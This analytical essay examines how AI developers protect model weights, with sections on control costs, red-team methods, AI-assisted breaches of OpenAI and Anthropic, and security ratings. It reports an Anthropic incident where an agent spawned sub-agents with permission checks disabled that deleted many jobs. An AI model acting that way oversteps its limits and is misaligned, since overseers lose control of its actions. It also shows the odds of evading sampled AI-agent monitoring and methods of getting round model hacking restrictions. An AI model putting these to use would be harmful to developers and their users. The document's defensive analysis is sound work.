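Losing one large customer could cost an AI developer as much as the controls do. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue, an average of 5 percent each. At the third-quarter rate, 5 percent is about $3.4 billion a year. Computing took 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, and subtracting that share leaves about $1.5 billion. Preventing a breach that would have driven away one such customer for a year would therefore cover the cost of the controls. No public case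 has tested this, and customers who depend on a model may stay after a breach, as most users of hacked cloud services do.

None of these sums includes the harm that people could do with a stolen model. Anthropic gave that harm as its reason for its ASL-3 controls. Because it falls mostly on people outside the company, a developer that compares only its own costs and losses will spend too little on protecting the weights.

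### The argument over speed

People who want more security point out that the leading developers can easily afford it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs should "frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

Others argue that money can't make up for lost time. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, wants stronger protection but accepts that isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access would slow the work. She says in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* that this carries a real economic cost. Security experts cited in the article attribute the gaps in the companies' defences to cost, competition and too little government involvement.

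Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of weights and intellectual property, according to its October 2026 share-sale filing, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On November 30, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, for security and alignment. It isn't clear whether these are one delay or two. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments.

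Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors. That warning is weak evidence of harm, since companies list almost anything that could go wrong in such filings. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Eleven days after its shares began trading, the company announced the longer delay anyway, so its managers evidently thought it could withstand the lost time. The delay would set Anthropic back less if rivals stopped too, and OpenAI had also paused some of its training earlier in the year.

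The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Security keys, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials take up minutes of people's time. Isolated clusters and access lists of a few dozen names can take up weeks, and much of the argument for them depends on the threat from state-backed attackers. The two sets of controls overlap at SL3, where RAND already calls for some work with model weights to be done on an isolated network.

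A developer that cares only about its lead can still compare the time a control costs with the time a theft would cost. The control is worth having when:

cut in the yearly chance of theft × lead lost to a theft > delay the control causes each year

Five minutes out of an eight-hour day is about 1 percent of working time. If research slows in proportion, the developer loses about four days a year. With a six-month lead at stake, the controls have to lower the yearly chance of theft by only about 2 percentage points to make up for that delay. A six-week delay would require a cut of 23 points, or about 12 if the lead is a year. If the new clusters protect models for three years, the delay averages two weeks a year, and the required cut for a six-month lead falls to about 8 points.

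This counts a theft as the loss of the whole lead, which is too pessimistic. A thief gets one model, without the staff, data and processors needed to build the next. A criminal gang might also sell the weights to someone who only wants to run them, in which case a rival gains nothing. The ordinary controls pass the test so easily that these corrections hardly matter. The corrections could determine whether isolation passes, but nobody has good figures for the chance of theft with or without it.

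The developer has more influence over how long the delay lasts. Building a restricted cluster while the previous model is still training takes mainly engineers' time. If they start only when the next model is ready to train, expensive processors may sit idle. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, a tenth of its computing capacity costs about $200,000 an hour, so leaving that tenth idle for two and a half hours would cost as much as security keys for all 5,000 employees. Leaving it idle for six weeks would cost about $207 million, slightly more than the whole yearly budget, unless the developer found other work for the machines. Anthropic similarly said it turned on its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether it needed them so that it could start improving them early.

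## Testing the controls against attackers who use AI

Even if a developer pays for every control in that budget, some may not work because a server has the wrong setting or an engineer has found a way around a rule. The developer can test each control separately, for example by loading a copied session cookie on another computer. But an intruder might avoid a control it has tested altogether, so the developer also needs people who attack the company as a criminal would.

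### Four kinds of test

| Method | What happens | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Software compares the settings of every account, server and app with the company's rules | Systems nobody has listed, and rules that are too loose |
| Penetration test | Hired testers spend a fixed time looking for as many flaws as they can in an agreed set of systems | Everything outside the agreed set |
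| Red team exercise | Hired testers get a goal and choose their own route, and most of the security staff don't know about it | Other routes, since the testers need only one |
| Bug bounty | Strangers look for flaws under published rules, and the company pays for those they report | Flaws that pay badly for the effort |

Large developers combine mock attacks with bounties. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous mock attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, and offered bounties of up to $100,000.

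A red team needs a goal that the developer can check. The goal could be to copy a harmless file of random data, stored beside the real weights with the same permissions, to a computer outside the company. A senior manager should agree in writing which systems are off limits and whom the testers call if they come across customer data. Part of the exercise can start from an ordinary employee's laptop and login, because testers may otherwise spend weeks trying to get a first login and the developer would learn nothing about the controls behind it.

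Tests often leave out vendors' systems because a developer can't authorize an attack on them without the vendor's consent. In 2026, testers got into both OpenAI and Anthropic through vendor software.

If two teams test the same systems separately, the developer can estimate how many flaws both missed:

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

If the teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 30. They have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to catch the flaws that are easy to find.

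### What to record

A list of flaws is useful for repairs, but the developer needs four other measurements to compare one test with the next:

1. **Coverage** is the share of all accounts to which a control applies, including accounts outside the central login.
2. **Time to detection** runs from the testers' entry to the first alert that a person acts on.
3. **Time to cut off** runs from that alert until every login and token the testers hold has stopped working. The testers should confirm this by trying them.
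4. **Distance** is how far they got, such as a first login, a second system, the target file or a copy of it outside.

The controls held if:

time to detection + time to cut off < time the testers needed to reach the goal

Suppose testers get in at 9:00 and have the file out by 14:00. The team responds to an alarm at 11:00 but doesn't close the testers' last open login until 16:00, two hours after the file was taken.

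The developer should also record how many hours and how much money the testers spent, because a company that withstands two people for a week might not withstand them for a month. Small samples can also be misleading. If a help desk correctly refuses all 20 test callers who ask for a reset, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

### Hacktron's test of OpenAI

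Hacktron, a startup that sells AI security testing, tested OpenAI in July 2026 under OpenAI's bug bounty. According to Mint, Hacktron's researchers found a flaw on July 23 in Discourse, the outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum. They asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to approved security professionals to write code to exploit the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had written working code.

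The researchers used the code to get into the forum's server, where they found users' login tokens. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and, to the researchers' surprise, also worked on ChatGPT. Through one employee's ChatGPT account, they could reach OpenAI's private code on GitHub. As proof, they proposed adding Hacktron's name to a documentation file, and they reported what they had found. OpenAI did not accept the change.

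Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that 72 hours passed between the first finding and the final fix. It also reports that OpenAI dealt with the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it and paid the researchers $6,500. In its statement, OpenAI thanked them for getting in touch and did not mention any alert from its own systems.

Hacktron says it could read files in a repository called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal (carried by Mint) that it contains the algorithms that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but they don't think it contains the weights. OpenAI says its review found only "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. These accounts are compatible, because Hacktron says it stopped once it realized it could reach sensitive data. A thief would have kept reading, so what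 Hacktron could reach matters more here than how much it read.

Hacktron had more to gain than the bounty. Its *Security research & insights* lists the OpenAI hack among posts that promote its products. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, its chief executive, Zhang, has since announced a partnership in which Hacktron's researchers will give priority to OpenAI's connections with third-party services, the kind of weakness they used in the hack.

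### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

Testers from Cathedral, a startup that works on hacking and defense for the US military and government, got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's systems themselves and failed, then used AI agents. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in outside suppliers' business software.

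The 12 hours don't include the preceding days, when the researchers may have learned things that helped the agents. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* adds that the published details don't show how much the agents did without human help.

*Hackeo a Anthropic* (Big Bang News, 2026) reports that Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic has not confirmed that list. It says the testers reached a "limited set" of systems and exposed business contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

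Anthropic said its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity, which implies that it missed the rest. Even its same-day response may have been too slow, because agents that get in within 12 hours can copy what they want before anyone cuts them off. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, Anthropic switched off the affected software until its makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that a repair should be judged by independent verification that the attack path is closed. A developer can get this verification by having the original testers try the same route again.

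Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and called Cathedral's national-security framing exaggerated. Both companies had money at stake. Cathedral raised $160 million in July, and three federal agencies had reportedly hired it to work on hostile-AI scenarios, so an alarming result helps it sell its services. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to play the result down. Cathedral has since gained another customer. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that OpenAI has formed a partnership with Cathedral and will quadruple its own bounties for critical findings.

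### Whether AI lifts commodity attackers over the old bar

Both teams were professionals, so their results are better evidence about mid-tier attackers than about criminals who buy their tools. At OpenAI, the model wrote the attack code, but the researchers did the rest by hand.

Hacktron has published the cost of a similar job, in which Claude Opus wrote an exploit for the outdated copy of Chrome inside Discord's desktop app. It took a week and $2,283 in fees, and a researcher spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. If the researcher's time is worth $100 an hour, the total is about $4,300, or $43 per company for a gang that could use the exploit against 100 companies. Almost any criminal could afford that, but the researcher had to know when the model was stuck and what to try next.

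The strongest models also have restrictions on hacking, which the approved version relaxes. Criminals can sometimes get around these restrictions. The security firm ThreatDown says they can buy illicit access to accounts with the approved version for as little as $800.

Models differ widely in how well they turn a known flaw into a working attack. Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software:

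| Model | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% |
| Each of the others tested | Fewer than 15 | Under 2% |

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" and a main reason for not releasing the model generally. ExploitGym's results predate Opus 5, though, and in Hacktron's test a single new release turned failure into success overnight.

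Open-weight models matter most for commodity attackers, because anyone can run them without the developer's restrictions. In Hacktron's comparison of eight models on one web application, open models came close to the best closed ones at finding flaws. In another of its tests, which gave all the models a working exploit to use against a new target, two leading closed models succeeded and three open ones failed. These are small tests by a company that sells such work, but they suggest that open models lag further behind closed ones in carrying out attacks than in finding flaws.

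The lag may not last. Ziegler of XBOW, another seller of automated security tests, told CyberScoop that cheaper models can now overtake the leading ones on some tasks because users can afford to run them many more times. He said that half a year earlier, the cheaper models would have gone off track during a long task. If a cheap model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, it has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, though repetition doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all.

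AI therefore seems to let commodity attackers write exploits for flaws in exposed software, a skill that used to belong to better groups. In RAND's classes, a group that can write exploits can also move quietly through a network and knows what to steal. An amateur with a good model may have the first skill without the others. None of these tests gave the tools to a novice, so this judgement rests on indirect evidence. A developer aiming only at SL2 should still expect opportunists to write exploits for its internet-facing software, a threat it once had to fear only from gangs.

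### Controls that lose value

Slow patching suffers first. A developer is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day it installs the fix:

days exposed = days to patch − days attackers need to build an exploit (or zero, if that is negative)

| Developer patches after | Exploit takes 3 weeks | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 days | 29 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 6 days |
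| 2 days | 0 | 1 day |

A seven-day patching target that would once have beaten attackers now leaves systems exposed to attack for most of a week. Discourse was running an outdated component when Hacktron found the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware, so an earlier update might have closed that route. Faster exploits also make it riskier to delay updates to avoid poisoned packages, so the security team must be able to approve an urgent fix within hours.

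AI also makes obscurity a weaker defense. Many companies run an old internal tool or a forgotten server that has escaped attack because no skilled person thought it worth a day's work. PentesterLab (2026) expects flaws to turn up in old, neglected code now that trying a few ideas takes almost no effort. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, agrees that attackers will soon find longstanding flaws in many systems, but argues that AI may eventually favor defenders because it makes the same flaws easier to find and fix.

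Defenders have one advantage because they can search their own code and settings without breaking in first. Brockman said that after the July incidents, OpenAI took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to look for weaknesses, and they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". Smaller companies can buy some of this testing. Hacktron advertises an AI penetration test at $350, or $18,200 a year if run weekly. An automated test at that price won't replace a red team, but the developer can repeat it whenever a stronger model comes out.

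### Controls that keep their value

A login key bound to the genuine site is as effective against a phishing message written by AI as against a clumsy one. Hacktron's researchers never faced such a key in their test because they took tokens from people who had already logged in.

Narrow permissions would have stopped them at that point. If the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum, breaking into its server would have exposed only the forum. OpenAI fixed this by narrowing what those tokens could do and canceling the affected ones. What a weak vendor exposes depends on how much access the company gives it, so Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs was too pessimistic when he told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with".

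Two-party authorization works as long as the second person checks the request. Hacktron could propose a change to OpenAI's code but couldn't put it in place without someone's approval. Reading the code didn't require approval, so the rule didn't protect the secrets in it.

How well egress limits work depends on the size of the weights and the capacity of the connection, and a better model changes neither. Faster attackers leave less time to detect them before the transfer starts, so the developer should rely on catching the transfer itself. The limits would have done little to protect the files in Monorepo.

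All four controls run on software that can have flaws. Hacktron describes using AI to find a flaw in a widely used VPN product that let anyone who knew a username bypass the login. The programs that check signatures, record approvals and enforce the cap should therefore be patched first. A red team should spend part of its time attacking them directly, starting with any that are reachable from the internet.

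## Where AI developers stand against the bar

Outsiders rarely get to attack an AI developer and publish the results, as Hacktron and Cathedral did. Most public judgements of AI developers' security rely on other evidence, much of it written by the developers themselves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
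|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | Which controls it means to have and which attackers it leaves out | Outsiders can't see the exceptions |
| Certificate | That an auditor checked a sample of controls | The agreed scope may leave out the weights |
| Outside-in assessment | Exposed servers, leaked keys, what current and former staff say | The assessor can't see access lists or approval records |
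| Audit with internal access | Whether the real settings match the company's claims | The auditor may see only what the company chooses to show |
| Hostile test | How far a particular team got in a particular time | The testers need only one route and may have to stop early |
| Incident | That a control failed, or held, against a real attacker | Nobody counts the incidents that nobody noticed |

A developer's claim to meet SL3 is weak evidence if nearly every developer would make it. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of leading developers meet SL3, and 95 percent of those that meet it say they do, as do 80 percent of those that don't. A claim then raises the chance that a developer meets SL3 only from 50 to 54 percent. If an audit with internal access passes 90 percent of the developers that meet SL3 and 20 percent of those that don't, a pass raises the chance from 50 to 82 percent.

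A company gains little by admitting that its security falls short, so outsiders can give an admission more weight than a claim of success. Incidents are also stronger evidence than their absence, since a single break-in proves that a gap existed, while a year without a known break-in may only mean that nobody was looking for one.

### The rating in the Financial Times

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The reviews assessed how well the defences would hold up and, according to newmoney, did not find that anyone had stolen a model.

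Brianna Rosen, research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a similar judgement on the record. Gupta quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She has studied their security practices, so her view is better evidence than a guess from published documents. She says stronger protection would require isolated networks, tighter control of suppliers and limits on employee access. All three appear in some form on RAND's SL3 list, so gaps in these areas may be what keeps the companies below SL3, though she was describing how to improve on current security, not SL3 in particular.

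According to newmoney, Anthropic told the newspaper that it had worked very hard to protect its most advanced models and had invested more in recent months. It called defending them against state hackers a national security matter that requires continued cooperation between industry and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* gives a shorter version of the replies. Neither company claimed to meet SL3 in either account.

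*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The four other accounts don't mention this. They name RAND as the author of the scale, and none of them identifies the reviewers. Faisal may have kept a detail that the others cut, but a single second-hand account isn't enough to rely on. If it is right, the reviewers worked from outside the company, and the true security level could be higher or lower than they thought.

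The phrase "at or just below" also covers both SL3, where a company should stop an organized gang, and SL2, where it may not. Gupta takes the rating to suggest that the companies can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, but that follows only if they are at SL3. How much "just below" matters depends on which control is missing. A company that lacks only the isolated network for a few researchers on RAND's list is probably still hard for a gang to steal from, but one that lacks only strong controls at its suppliers may not be.

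Other outside estimates add little. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, on the blog attacksurfaceai, calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. That agrees with the Financial Times, but both may draw on the same public documents and circle of experts. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, reached an earlier and harsher judgement after speaking with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. According to The Washington Times's (2024) summary of its findings, some labs' protection against espionage was "pitiful". Insiders know about gaps that no scan can find, though the ones who agree to talk may be the unhappiest. The interviews also took place about a year before Anthropic introduced ASL-3.

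### What Anthropic has claimed and admitted

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was applying its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4. It wrote that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it already knew of exceptions it still had to close. Anthropic was therefore claiming to have largely met a standard it had written itself, and it published no outside audit of the weights' security to support the claim.

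Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 14, 2026 is more informative. The best short account for a security reader is rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. Anthropic's protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of new zero-day exploits, and the company added that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop them.

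An appendix lists ten controls that protect the weights:

- For logins, Anthropic uses hardware security keys, checks on the device, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations.
- For computers and networks, it uses software allowlisting, separated networks and central monitoring for unusual behaviour.
- For the weights themselves, it uses two-party approval, limits on outgoing data and restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can store them.

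The list matches most of what RAND recommends against criminals, and hourly re-authentication is stricter than the 12-hour sessions that would already stop a buyer of old infostealer logs. But Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. If the six were chosen at random, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of two-party approval and the limit on outgoing data has a hidden caveat. Anthropic is sensible not to publish its weaknesses, but as a result public readers can't tell a control with a trivial exception from one that is half finished.

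Anthropic also gave three reasons why the weights will become harder to protect. New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies. Models improve faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic closes other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as distillation through customer accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. The last reason applies to criminals too, because people who now pay for distilled answers might start paying gangs for the weights.

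#### What went wrong inside

An outsider can learn more from the incidents in the August report than from the list of controls, because the incidents show how controls failed in practice. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. This appears to be Anthropic's account of the access that Bloomberg reported at the time. A key limited to the models the vendors needed for their work would not have included Mythos Preview.

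The second failure lasted much longer. From May 2025, when Anthropic announced ASL-3, until April 2026, the company's human-feedback vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology answers. About 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of anything they would have caught, so the logs didn't show the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorized tests, the search flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. The filters restrict how the models are used and don't protect the weights, but Anthropic wrongly believed for eleven months that they were on, and the same could happen with an access rule.

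In the third case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the damage. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. Its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee and every task on sensitive clusters.

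The gaps in that monitoring also matter for ordinary theft, because an intruder with a stolen account could use the company's agents. Anthropic checks a quarter of the riskier actions by its common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If the sampling is random, an intruder who sends 100 requests from a home-made agent as part of that other traffic has an 82 percent chance of avoiding every check.

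A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking this monitoring from within and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The weights need the same kind of check, but there is no public sign that they have had one.

Even a sympathetic reader has to take the rest on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) had a higher opinion of the company after reading its report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

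#### What the rewritten policy promises

Anthropic made the ASL-3 claim under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The version it adopted in February 2026 has three main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of Anthropic's own plans, and regular Risk Reports. It also sets rules for outside reviewers and redactions. It no longer includes Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fall short.

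Version 2.2 contained a promise that outsiders could accuse Anthropic of breaking. The new policy gives them more facts but fewer fixed standards to measure those facts against. The change may have made the company more candid, because the August report would have been hard to write under a policy that turned each admission into a possible breach.

### The dispute over hosting partners

While version 2.2 was in force, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was not keeping its ASL-3 promise. His argument has four steps:

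1. The policy promises strong protection against "corporate espionage teams".
2. Anthropic's models run in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.
3. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, that company's spies would have nearly unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.
4. Anthropic is therefore not protected against some of the corporate spies it named.

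Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of it, and a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attacker, regardless of how motivated those attackers were.

Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where its models run and had made no exceptions for cloud partners. He later told Habryka that the May 14, 2025 policy update had addressed the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

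Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made that second argument in more detail. He reads "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, wherever they work, which puts an executive at a host outside the standard. He doubted that such executives would approve a theft, and said that at this level of ability he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He also said he would press for clearer wording in the next version.

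The two replies are compatible, because Clinton's first answer is about how well Anthropic protects its partners' environments and Karnofsky's is about which thieves the standard covers. In these replies, only Clinton claims that the weights are safe at the hosts.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's list of attackers includes "internal employees", and the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders read most naturally as dividing that group. The policy also had a separate rule for models in a partner's environment, which would be odd if the partner's staff already counted as insiders. In Karnofsky's favor, security specialists often use "insider" for anyone with authorized access, including contractors, and he cited a US government page in support. Habryka was 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would side with him, but he conceded that Anthropic's reading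 was "not wholly inconsistent".

Outsiders cannot determine from the available facts whether AI developers meet the bar. The nine controls that Anthropic requires of its partners protect against a partner's technicians because the partner's managers enforce them. They offer little protection against the managers, who could in principle order staff to approve a request or turn off a log. Confidential computing could reduce that risk.

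Most developers have more reason to worry about a bribed technician or a gang inside a partner's network than about a host's executives, and the definition of "insider" matters for those threats too. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, where readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky rejected the estimate and said that partners have fewer staff with authorized access than Anthropic does. If each excluded person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selling access in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 22 percent for 2,500 people and 0.7 percent for 75. Anthropic could therefore settle the part of the dispute that concerns criminals by publishing the number of people excluded, without resolving what "insider" means.

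### OpenAI and the other developers

**OpenAI** has described multi-person approval and time-limited access for unreleased weights, but it has published less than Anthropic about exceptions. More of the evidence about OpenAI comes from incidents, such as the poisoned code libraries, the Mixpanel theft and Hacktron's test. According to attacksurfaceai, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. None of these intruders is known to have reached weights.

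**Google DeepMind** uses RAND's levels as targets in its Frontier Safety Framework, which makes its aims easier to compare than most. Google has published how it protects its production services and has required staff to use security keys since 2017, so it probably has the most experience with the ordinary controls. It is unknown how far DeepMind's research clusters follow the same rules. Despite Google's controls, Linwei Ding was able to upload more than 1,000 of its confidential files. Google serves its models mainly from its own data centers, so it mostly avoids the dispute over hosts. The Financial Times rating, as others have reported it, doesn't cover the company.

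**Meta** has promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it. It has not signed the EU's code, so it doesn't have to send the AI Office the security report that signatories do. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so theft is hardly a concern for those.

**xAI** claimed in its 2025 risk management framework that its security could stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. That is close to a claim of SL3, and no outside check of it is public. The same year, KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee had left a key to private, unreleased models in public code for about two months. xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code, so it must name the attackers that its defences should stop.

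**DeepSeek**, a leading Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its main models, so an outsider has little reason to steal them after release. Its customers' data is still worth stealing. In January 2025 Wiz found a DeepSeek database that was open to the internet without a password and contained chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. How DeepSeek protects its unreleased models is unknown.

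| Control | Who claims it | Who has checked it | What incidents suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Anthropic, Google | No published check from inside | Google had reported no phished work accounts by 2018. At OpenAI, copied tokens made the login irrelevant |
| Two-party approval for weights | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unknown | No known case tests it |
| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic | Unknown | No known attempt to move weights out |
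| Software allowlisting | Anthropic | Unknown | Poisoned libraries ran inside OpenAI's approved tools |
| Narrow tokens and keys | OpenAI, after Hacktron's test | Hacktron found the gap; any check of the repair is unknown | A vendor's key opened Mythos Preview |
| Limits on vendors | Anthropic, OpenAI | Hostile testers got into both through vendors' software | The weakest area in public view |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Anthropic | A METR staff member, who found flaws | An agent deleted jobs unseen |
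| Weights limited to staff who need them | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Unknown | Meta's 2023 leak came from copies outside the company |
| Security at hosting partners | Anthropic | Unknown | No known theft |

Outsiders have tested the controls that an intruder meets first and found them inadequate. Nobody has published a test of the controls around the model weights, so the lack of incidents in those rows is weak evidence that these controls work.

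### Rules on disclosure and audit

Governments have begun to require some of this information. In the EU, the AI Office receives the signatories' security reports. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that break the AI Act. The reports go to officials, so the public may learn little from them.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report other thefts under that rule.

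Illinois will require audits from 2028. These could provide an outside check of the actual security settings, the type of evidence most lacking for model weights. Their value will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, a company with modest promises will pass easily, and a disputed definition such as Anthropic's "insider" would go unchallenged. An audit against a fixed list such as SL3 would allow comparisons between companies.

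The auditors' method matters as much. An auditor who samples 59 accounts and finds that all of them reject one-time codes can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one account in 20 still accepts them. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below one in 600, the level needed against a large phishing campaign, would take a sample of about 1,800, so checking every account in the login records is easier. Auditors could also send approvers improper requests to see whether they refuse them, and ask for the unredacted list of exceptions.

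Some people inside the companies also want outsiders to have more access. On the day the Financial Times story appeared, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to see developers' internal systems and assess their models and safety measures, according to Daily Sabah.

### Why weights may be better guarded than code and ideas

SL3 covers only the model weights, so a developer could fully meet it and still have its research stolen by an ordinary criminal gang.

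The weights are also easier to defend, because they are large and few people need to handle them directly. Of Anthropic's ten controls, the two-party rule, the outgoing-data limit and the storage restriction help mainly with large files. The other seven could protect research too if Anthropic applies them throughout the company, but it hasn't made clear whether it does.

The known incidents fit this pattern. The 2023 hacker at OpenAI got messages, Ding took design documents, Hacktron reached a code repository, and Cathedral's testers exposed Slack messages. This doesn't prove that weights are safe, since Hacktron stopped on purpose and a careful thief might never be discovered.

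How much this matters depends on who the thief sells to. A stolen model is out of date within a year or so. A training method that halves the computing needed would have saved about $39 million on a run that cost as much as GPT-4's, and would save more on every later run. Only a company that already trains large models can use such a method, so a gang would have to find one willing to pay, or extort the owner. A group that wants help with a weapon gains nothing from a training method unless it can also pay for the training, so developers are right to guard the weights first against that danger. Their commercial secrets depend on the ordinary controls over logins, vendors and staff access, which have the longest public record of failures.
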